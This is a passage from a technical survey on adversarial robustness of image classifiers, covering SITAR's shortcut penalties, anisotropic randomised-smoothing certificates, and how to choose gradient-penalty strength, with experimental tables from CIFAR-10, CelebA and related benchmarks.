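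| Task | Likely shortcut | Ordinary training | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 27.51% | 54.40% | 58.88% |
| Attractiveness (CelebA) | Smiling | 15.29% | 53.10% | 60.95% |
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 23.85% | 11.21% | 31.04% |

All three tasks have two classes, so guessing would give about 50% in every group. SITAR improves on the alternatives but still does worse than guessing for birds. Pal and colleagues attribute the bird result to the difficulty of isolating a whole background in a few latents.

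With a pretrained network and training data that included counterexamples, SITAR scored 87.3% on birds, against 72.6% for ordinary training and 86.7% for the best competitor. Models in those experiments were chosen by their accuracy on the worst group, which required labeling the shortcuts in the validation images. On tissue slides from hospitals not seen in training, SITAR scored 83.26%, which was 1.6 points above ordinary training, but this gain was smaller than the variation between SITAR's own runs.

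### When the most predictive axis is the true class

SITAR assumes that shortcuts predict the label better than the real features do. The coloured digits satisfy this by construction. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, which limits its correlation to 0.5, and several latents share that information. When colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, its correlation can reach 0.8, and a single latent can encode it.

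The assumption is false in the two-pixel example, where SITAR would put nearly all its noise on the left pixel, which an ideal penalty would spare.

If no other feature predicts the label, the classifier keeps using the penalised one with smaller scores, and its predictions may not change. On the version of the digits without a colour shortcut, SITAR scored 68.8% on test images like the training images, while ordinary training scored 74.4%. Since guessing gives 50%, SITAR lost almost a quarter of ordinary training's margin over guessing. Pal and colleagues describe this as a modest trade-off, explaining that the consistency term does not remove a feature and that without a shortcut the noise spreads more evenly over the latents. A better autoencoder could widen the accuracy gap, because it might encode the true class in a single latent that correlates very highly with the label.

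The greater danger arises when a shortcut is present but is the weaker predictor. Suppose latent u₁ is the true feature and always equals the label, 1 or −1, while u₂ is a shortcut that equals it 90% of the time. Their correlations with the label are 1 and 0.8. A linear classifier with squared loss and no penalty puts all its weight on u₁. Add the penalty λ(v₁²w₁² + v₂²w₂²), and the weights become proportional to

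w₁: 0.36 + 0.64λ and w₂: 0.8λ.

At λ = 1, the shortcut has 80% as much weight as the true feature. Beyond λ = 2.25 it has more, and the classifier misclassifies every example in which the two disagree. SITAR's rule here creates the dependence on a shortcut that it is supposed to remove. With an isotropic penalty, the weights of the true feature and the shortcut would be proportional to 0.36 + λ and 0.8λ, so the true feature would have the larger weight at any penalty strength.

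No one can tell from the training data which case applies when both features are available. Where colour matched the label in every training image, SITAR scored 70.8% on test images of the same kind, and ordinary training scored 100%. SITAR's lower score counts as a success only because the benchmark's designers had decided that colour was irrelevant. If the task had been to recognise colours, SITAR would still have learned to rely on shape from the same images and labels.

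### Certificates with a different radius in each direction

Randomised smoothing can also use anisotropic noise. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *ANCER*, prove that with Gaussian noise of covariance Σ, no change δ can alter the prediction if

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < ½ [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are again the probabilities of the two most likely classes under the noise. The guaranteed region is an ellipsoid. With p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.01 and noise levels of 1 and 0.1 in two directions, it extends 2.3 in one direction and 0.23 in the other.

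The guarantee against an attacker limited by Euclidean length covers only the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. The direction with the least noise sets that ball's radius, which is only 0.23. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same limit for many other noise distributions and norms. Pure tangent noise would give no Euclidean guarantee, because it adds no noise off the surface.

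ANCER chooses the noise separately for each test image. It maximises the volume of the ellipsoid while requiring the largest ball inside it to be at least as large as the best that isotropic noise can achieve. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, 51% of images had both a correct prediction and a guaranteed Euclidean radius of 0.5 when all images shared one noise level. This rose to 62% with the best isotropic level for each image and 77% with ANCER. For networks trained by a method that directly enlarges the certified radius, the best isotropic level for each image gave 66% and ANCER gave 67%, so the gain depends heavily on the network.

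Choosing the noise separately for each image complicates the guarantee, because a slightly altered image may get different noise and hence a different prediction. The system therefore stores the regions it has already certified and checks every new image against them. As a result, its answers depend on the order in which images arrive, and it slows down as it stores more regions.

An ellipsoid also describes where the classifier's prediction stays constant, even if the true class changes there. If a classifier ignores an important feature, its ellipsoid will be long in that feature's direction. ANCER can find directions in which a network is stable, but a person still has to judge whether the network should be stable in those directions.

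### How each method chooses its directions

| Method | Source of the directions | Assumption about the class | Changes with little or no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein penalty | Positions and brightness of the pixels | Moving brightness a short way preserves it | Light added to black areas, uniform brightening |
| Tangent propagation | Distortions listed by a developer | The listed distortions preserve it | Everything else |
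| Tangent, geodesic and Brownian noise | Shape of the data surface | Short moves along the surface preserve it | Changes that leave the surface |
| SITAR | Correlation of the latents with the labels | The most predictive latents do not define it | Latents that predict the label poorly |

Tangent propagation's assumption is the easiest to check, because a person can see that a slightly rotated digit is still the same digit, but the method covers the fewest directions. The Wasserstein penalty covers far more. Its assumption is plausible for slight shifts of an object's outline, but moving a little ink can also turn a 3 into an 8. The data surface describes which inputs are plausible but contains no information about labels. SITAR is the only one of the four that uses labels to determine what the classifier should rely on less.

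A developer could combine these sources, for instance by penalising all directions mildly, known distortions more strongly, and directions that separate reliable examples of different classes hardly at all. The mild penalty would limit sensitivity in directions that tangent methods leave unpenalised. The experiments offer little guidance on such a mixture because they measured different things: weak attacks and translations for the Wasserstein penalty, regression error for noise on surfaces, and resistance to shortcuts for SITAR. None tested an anisotropic penalty against AutoAttack or an attack designed to exploit the penalty, such as one that brightens only black regions or moves inputs only off the data surface.

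## How the strength of the penalty is set

The weight λ determines how much training flattens the classifier. Developers can derive it from the noise they expect or from the attacks they want to resist, or they can try several values and decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Both derivations rely on approximations, so in practice developers use the derived value as a starting point for trying others.

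### Three meanings of the weight

For the loss ½(f − t)² and the penalty (λ/2)‖∇f‖², the small-noise expansion gives λ = σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the input noise. A developer who expects sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would therefore start with λ = 0.0004. This value prepares the network for random noise, which rarely points in the direction that increases the loss most.

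For the objective L + λ‖∇L‖∗, the weight λ is the attack budget ε, because the added term is the first-order estimate of how much an attacker can raise the loss. If the norm is squared, λ is no longer the attack budget. In Finlay and Oberman's derivation of the squared penalty, the attacker maximizes the loss minus a term that grows with the size of the attack, and the best attack on each example has length 2λ‖∇L‖∗. At λ = 0.1, this is 0.1 for an example whose gradient has norm 0.5, but only 0.002 for one whose gradient has norm 0.01. A squared penalty therefore trains the network against sizeable attacks where the loss is steep, but only against very small ones where the network is already confident.

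The weight λ also sets the trade-off between training loss and smoothness. At the minimum of loss + λ × penalty, lowering the penalty by a small amount would raise the training loss by λ times that amount. The right weight depends on how much the developer values smoothness, so the training data do not determine it. Developers usually choose it by training networks at several weights and comparing them on validation data, which are examples kept out of training.

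### Why weights do not transfer between experiments

A value of λ means little without the input units, the norm and the loss. The table shows how λ must change with them to keep the same balance between loss and penalty. Unless stated otherwise, the penalty is the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient of f.

| Change | Effect | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 | Squared gradient falls by a factor of 65,025 | 65,025λ |
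| Loss is (f − t)² instead of ½(f − t)² | Loss doubles | 2λ |
| Same change, with a penalty on the squared loss gradient | Loss doubles and penalty quadruples | λ/2 |
| Loss is a sum over n examples, while the penalty stays an average | Loss grows by a factor of n | nλ |
| Squared ℓ1 norm, with 3,072 derivatives of equal size | Penalty grows by a factor of 3,072 | λ/3,072 |

Image classifiers often receive standardised pixels, whose values have been divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.225, the penalty weight must be about 20 times as large as for raw brightness to have the same effect. If the standard deviation differs between colour channels, a penalty that is isotropic in standardised units weights the channels unequally in raw brightness.

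No fixed factor converts the weight of a penalty on the logit Jacobian into the weight of a penalty on the loss gradient, because the ratio between the two penalties depends on the network's confidence in each prediction and so changes during training.

### Selection rules from inverse problems

The discrepancy principle, associated with the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Morozov, starts from an estimate of the size of the errors in the measurements. A solution whose misfit to the measurements is smaller than that estimate must be fitting some of the errors. The rule therefore selects the λ at which the misfit equals the expected error. For 100 measurements, each with an error of standard deviation 0.1, the squared residuals should add up to about 1.

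In classification, the counterpart of measurement error is label error. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, a network that reproduces 99% of the labels has learned many of the mistakes. Such a close fit is a useful warning sign, but the label error rate cannot be used to set a penalty for robustness. If the labels were perfect, matching the training error to the label error would require an exact fit, however vulnerable the classifier was, because this rule accounts for errors in the targets, while an attacker changes the inputs.

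Cross-validation carries over better to neural classifiers. It splits the data into parts and, for each candidate λ, trains the network on all but one part, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. It then selects the λ with the lowest average error. Because training a large network repeatedly takes a lot of compute, developers usually use a single validation set instead.

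The penalty strength that validation selects depends on which error the developer measures. In the linear example with two Gaussian classes, clean accuracy was highest with no penalty, so cross-validation on clean inputs would have rejected the penalty that raised robust accuracy from 74.7% to 93.0%. A developer who wants robustness has to attack the validation inputs too. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, did this to choose when to stop adversarial training, keeping the version of the network with the highest validation accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. For gradient penalties, a weak attack would make this selection unreliable, since a heavy penalty could get the highest accuracy by masking gradients.

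### Limits set by the distance between classes

The distance between classes limits the attack budget. If an attacker can move each of two examples from different classes half the distance between them, both can end up at the same point, where any classifier must get one of them wrong.

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, used the same distance to set a level of random noise. Their procedure finds the smallest distance between any two examples of different classes and halves it to get r. It then adds uniform random noise of up to r to each coordinate of the test inputs and calculates

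MSCR = (accuracy with noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy.

MSCR stands for minimal separation corruption robustness. Because the noisy copies of different classes do not overlap, a negative MSCR measures a loss of accuracy that a suitable classifier could in principle avoid.

On CIFAR-10, r was about 0.106, which matches the measurements by Yang and colleagues. Siedel and colleagues trained wide residual networks with different amounts of uniform noise and averaged the results over 20 runs.

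| Largest training noise per pixel | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with test noise up to 0.106 | Accuracy with test noise up to 0.15 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 59.3% | 37.5% | −35.4% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 67.5% | 42.8% | −26.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | 65.3% | −7.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | 77.3% | −0.4% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | 86.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.15 | 82.0% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 2.7% |

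Training with noise of up to 0.07 removed almost all the avoidable loss but lowered clean accuracy by three points. Clean accuracy was highest, at 91.93%, with noise of up to 0.01, about a tenth of r, but this was not significantly better than training without noise.

A second experiment used 4,674 points in two dimensions and a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Here r was 0.004, but the best training noise was 0.007. Training with this noise cut the clean error from 0.47% to 0.22%, a statistically significant gain over 1,200 runs. The best noise was well above r in this experiment but far below it in the first. Accuracy also did not drop suddenly when the noise passed r. Siedel and colleagues conclude that the class distance did not help them find the best training noise.

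This is unsurprising for images, because r describes the worst direction and random noise is seldom in that direction. Uniform noise of up to 0.106 has a standard deviation of 0.061. If two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.1 per pixel, they are about 5.5 apart in Euclidean distance, and the midpoint between them is 45 standard deviations from each. Such noise would almost never turn one image into the other, so the loss of clean accuracy at that level probably has other causes.

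MSCR used alone is also a poor guide to the best strength, since the network with the lowest clean accuracy had the highest MSCR. A classifier that ignored its input would have an MSCR of exactly zero, the value meant to indicate no avoidable loss. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes this point about consistency in general. A classifier that always predicts the same class is completely consistent, but with K classes its accuracy can be as low as 1/K.

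Even for attacks, the minimum over a whole data set may be too strict, because it depends on only two examples. Suppose that, among 50,000 images, the closest pair from different classes is 0.2 apart and every other such pair is more than 0.4 apart. A budget of 0.15 makes only one training error unavoidable, but a rule based on the minimum would forbid that budget. If one image appears twice with different labels, the minimum is zero and the rule forbids any noise. Collecting more data can only lower the minimum.

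The share of examples that have a neighbour of another class within 2ε is more informative. Once a person has checked the closest pairs for wrong labels, this share is an upper limit on the training errors that a budget of ε makes unavoidable. But it describes only the examples in the data set, and Tramèr and colleagues used human-judged edits to show that the classes themselves can be much closer together.

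### What changes as the strength increases

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, tested what a stronger penalty flattens first. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise training, adversarial training or a penalty on the squared change in output under noise, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate 128 directions along the data surface at each image. They then took random steps of a fixed length along the surface or perpendicular to it and measured how much the output changed.

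With little or no regularisation, the networks were more sensitive to steps off the surface than to steps along it. Stronger regularisation reduced the off-surface sensitivity and at first left the on-surface sensitivity almost unchanged. Beyond a certain strength, the on-surface sensitivity fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues call these stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true probability of every class.

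An isotropic penalty can have this uneven effect because the classification loss opposes only part of it. The squared gradient splits into two parts,

‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f along the surface‖² + ‖∇f off the surface‖².

If all the examples lie on a surface, the loss depends only on the function's values there. Training can therefore reduce how much the function varies away from the surface without fitting the examples less well, but reducing how much it varies along the surface eventually makes the classes harder to separate.

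Ridge regression has the same stages, because its shrinkage factor, s²/(s² + λ), falls first in the directions where the inputs vary least.

| λ | Coefficient kept where s² = 0.1 | Coefficient kept where s² = 100 | Corresponding stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 99.99% | Weak |
| 1 | 9% | 99% | Bayes-aligned |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9% | Excessive |

The comparison assumes that the directions with little variation carry no information about the class. When they do, accuracy can start to fall in the middle stage.

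Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks. Their measurements also understate what an attacker can do off the surface. CIFAR-10 images have 2,944 dimensions off the estimated surface, so a random step in those dimensions changes a linear function about 54 times less than a step of the same length along the off-surface gradient. Along the 128-dimensional surface, the factor is only about 11. If random steps of equal length have the same effect on and off the surface, the off-surface gradient is therefore almost five times as long as the on-surface one. This means a network can reach the middle stage and still be vulnerable off the surface.

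In the middle stage, the input gradients also came to resemble the direction in which an image becomes more probable, as estimated by a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise). The resemblance peaked at an intermediate penalty strength and declined as the penalty got stronger. A developer could treat a decline as a sign that the penalty is too strong, but the experiments did not test this way of choosing the strength, and measuring the resemblance requires a good image generator.

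Pang and colleagues varied β, the weight TRADES gives to differences between clean and attacked outputs, using a wide residual network and a million generated CIFAR-10 images. They reported robust accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.6% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 61.1% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 60.1% |

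Halving β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by two points without lowering robust accuracy. Choosing the strength by the highest robust accuracy alone would have selected β = 4 and missed about a third of this gain. In the ImageNet sweep described earlier, a heavier gradient penalty likewise added little robustness and reduced clean accuracy. When several strengths perform about equally well under attack, the weakest is usually the best choice.

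### A different strength for each example

A single λ weights the penalty equally for an image surrounded by others of its class and for one close to another class. A developer could instead give each example its own weight λᵢ and add the average of λᵢ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² to the loss. Pang and colleagues list reweighting individual examples among existing strategies for easing the trade-off in adversarial training, but they do not test it.

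One way to choose the weights is to set σᵢ to a quarter of the distance from example i to the nearest example of another class. In the earlier calculation with two training points, noise at that level left the scores almost unchanged. Examples with distances of 0.4 and 4 would get noise levels of 0.1 and 1, so their penalty weights σᵢ² would differ by a factor of 100.

The common penalties do roughly the opposite, because they are strongest on examples that the classifier is undecided about or gets wrong. These examples often lie where the classes are closest together. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the most vulnerable predictions, but it also constrains the function most where it may need to change quickly.

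With weights based on distance, a mislabelled image in the middle of another class and its correctly labelled neighbours would get almost no penalty. The network's output could then change sharply to fit the wrong label, which a uniform penalty would discourage. Distance in pixel space is also a crude measure of how easily one class turns into another.

### Following the true probabilities instead of staying constant

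Varying the weight still leaves zero slope as the ideal at every example. Pang and colleagues argue that this ideal is wrong wherever the true class probabilities change. Let p*(x) be the true probabilities at x and p(x) the network's. The usual robust error in adversarial training is the average over x of

max KL(p*(x) ‖ p(x′)), taken over every x′ within the attack budget.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The formula compares the network's output at x′ with the true probabilities at x, so it rewards local invariance, meaning the same output throughout the neighbourhood. Pang and colleagues replace it with the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

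max KL(p*(x′) ‖ p(x′)).

Under SCORE, the network has to match the true probabilities at each x′, a property called local equivariance. For example, suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.5 at x and 0.7 at x′. A network that returns both probabilities correctly has a usual robust error of 0.087 for this pair and a SCORE of zero. A network that returns 0.5 at both points has a usual robust error of zero and a SCORE of 0.082.

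For small budgets, they derive a first-order formula that shows what this means for a gradient penalty. Measured with the ℓ1 distance between probabilities, SCORE is approximately

standard error + 2ε × average of ‖∇p*(x) − ∇p(x)‖∗,

where the gradients are those of the probability of the most likely class. The formula assumes that the network underestimates that probability and overestimates the others. An ordinary penalty pulls the network's gradient towards zero, whereas this term pulls it towards the true gradient. It would not flatten the change between classes, because the true probabilities change there too.

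The obstacle is that nobody knows p* or its gradient for real images. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the necessary gradients with generative methods, but the estimates were too variable to be useful. They therefore bound SCORE using the usual robust error R. If both errors use a true distance measure in place of KL, then

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. A perfect classifier has R = C. Once training pushes R below C, the network must be smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional demonstration where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell at first and began to rise when R reached about that value.

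In principle, this determines how strong the penalty should be, because the classifier should be exactly as smooth as the true probabilities. But C is unknown in practice. The bound still suggests that training length matters as well as the penalty weight, since stopping early can keep R from falling too far.

The practical method replaces KL with the squared difference between probabilities. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this change, together with a limit on the size of the loss, raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and its robust accuracy from 49.1% to 49.6%. With a much larger network and a million generated images, the best version reached 88.6% clean and 63.7% robust accuracy. These were among the best results in 2022, but the leading network in May 2026 had a robust accuracy ten points higher.

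The experiments support the new loss more than the idea of equivariance. The modified training still uses the original label or the clean output as the target for attacked images, because p*(x′) is not available. Pang and colleagues also assume that the most likely class stays the same for every perturbation within the attack budget. The method therefore cannot teach a network to respond to edits within that budget that change the class.

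### Adding class separation to the objective

Another option is to keep the noise and add a term that pushes the classes apart. Nguyen and colleagues do this in the features q(x), the numbers that enter the network's last linear layer. For each class c they compute the average feature vector m_c and penalise

[max(0, ‖q(x) − m_c‖ − δᵥ)]²

for clean training images, and the same expression with q(x + ξ) for noisy ones. Both terms are zero when the features lie within a distance δᵥ of the class average. A third term moves each average away from the boundaries with other classes. In feature space these boundaries are flat, so the distance from m_c to the boundary with class i has an exact formula:

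D = |(w_c − wᵢ)·m_c + b_c − bᵢ| / ‖w_c − wᵢ‖,

where w and b are the weights and biases of the last layer. If m_c is on the correct side, the term is max(0, δ_d − D) for the closest boundary. On the wrong side, D is added instead of subtracted.

If the clean terms are all zero and δ_d exceeds δᵥ, every training image is at least δ_d − δᵥ from the boundaries of its class in feature space. If only compact classes or only distant boundaries were required, a network could meet the requirement by shrinking or enlarging all its features and adjusting the last layer to compensate, without changing any prediction. Requiring both removes this feature-space version of the rescaling problem with logits.

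Nguyen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.06, about 15/255. Stability training, one of the comparison methods, penalises the distance between the clean and noisy features of each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Test noise σ = 8/255 | Test noise σ = 16/255 | Test noise σ = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.7% | 87.7% | 64.9% | 50.3% |
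| Noisy images | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.5% | 91.2% | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Stability training | 91.1% | 91.3% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| Noise and class separation | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 89.4% |

At the same noise level, the added terms recovered the clean accuracy that noise training had lost. Including clean images in training, a simpler remedy, recovered about 60% of that loss. The reported uncertainties come from repeated draws of the test noise, so they do not measure variation between trained networks.

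Siedel and colleagues attribute the positive MSCR values to misclassified images near the boundary, which noise can push to the correct side. The table also suggests that some networks may have a positive MSCR because they were trained less on clean images. The network trained only on noisy images was slightly more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, and including clean images in training removed this difference.

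A strength that suits one kind of corruption can be harmful for another. In a test on photographs of dry, wet and icy roads, training only on noisy images raised accuracy under Gaussian noise of σ = 40/255 from 59% to 95%, but lowered it from 90% to 80% when black patches covered parts of the photographs. The method with class separation scored 94% with the same patches. The test set had only about 380 photographs, but these differences are large.

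These experiments used random corruptions, so they do not show whether the networks would resist an attack. A wide gap in feature space does not guarantee a wide gap in input space, because a steep network can turn a small change in the image into a large change in the features.

A related idea is to control how quickly the classes separate from one layer to the next. Treat the examples in a training batch as the nodes of a graph, and let Mᵢⱼ be the similarity between the features of examples i and j at some layer. If the vector s is 1 for examples of class c and 0 for the rest, then

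sᵀ(D − M)s = sum of Mᵢⱼ over all i in class c and all j in other classes,

where D here is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of M, and D − M is the graph's Laplacian. The penalty is the absolute change in this number between successive layers, added up over classes and layers. Suppose that a batch has two examples from each of two classes, and that the similarity between classes falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in one layer. The sum over the four pairs falls from 2.4 to 0.4, giving a penalty of 2 for each class. A sudden fall means that the layer has stretched the space between the classes, which can make the network steep there. The penalty leaves the network free to respond to differences between classes, but it controls stretching only between the examples in the batch, and an attacker can choose other directions.

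### A procedure for choosing the strength

No formula finds the best λ, but the results above support parts of a practical procedure.

1. Fix the threat before training. Choose the norm, the budget and the units of the input, and decide how much clean accuracy each class can afford to lose. The theory gives a starting weight of σ² for noise or ε for an unsquared penalty in the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on brightness from 0 to 1, this is an ℓ1 penalty with a weight of 0.031.

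2. Measure the distance from each example to the nearest example of another class, and inspect the closest pairs for wrong labels. These distances can show that an attack budget is too large for the data. In the experiments by Siedel and colleagues, they did not predict the best amount of training noise.

3. Train networks at several strengths, including λ = 0, with weights spaced by factors of about three. There is good evidence that both weak and excessive penalties exist, but the useful range varies between tasks. Optimisation can fail at high weights, so the learning rate may need to change as well. Srinivas and colleagues lowered it in proportion to the increase in λ for their strongest penalties.

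4. Plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy on validation data, for each class as well as overall. The calculations for a surrounded class and the measurements of randomised smoothing by Mohapatra and colleagues both show that an average can hide the loss of a class. Direct evidence for gradient penalties is thinner. With 500 validation images in a class and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so small differences between strengths may be due to chance.

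5. Attack the most promising networks with AutoAttack and with an attack designed for the penalty, then run the chosen network once on the test set. This step has strong support, because many defences with small gradients have failed against better attacks.

6. Edit some inputs so that people agree that the class has changed, keeping the edits within the attack budget. Compare how often the penalised network and the network with λ = 0 give the new label. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this test can reveal failures that robust accuracy counts as successes, but they tested adversarially trained and certified networks. There is no established rule for how many such failures should lead a developer to lower λ.
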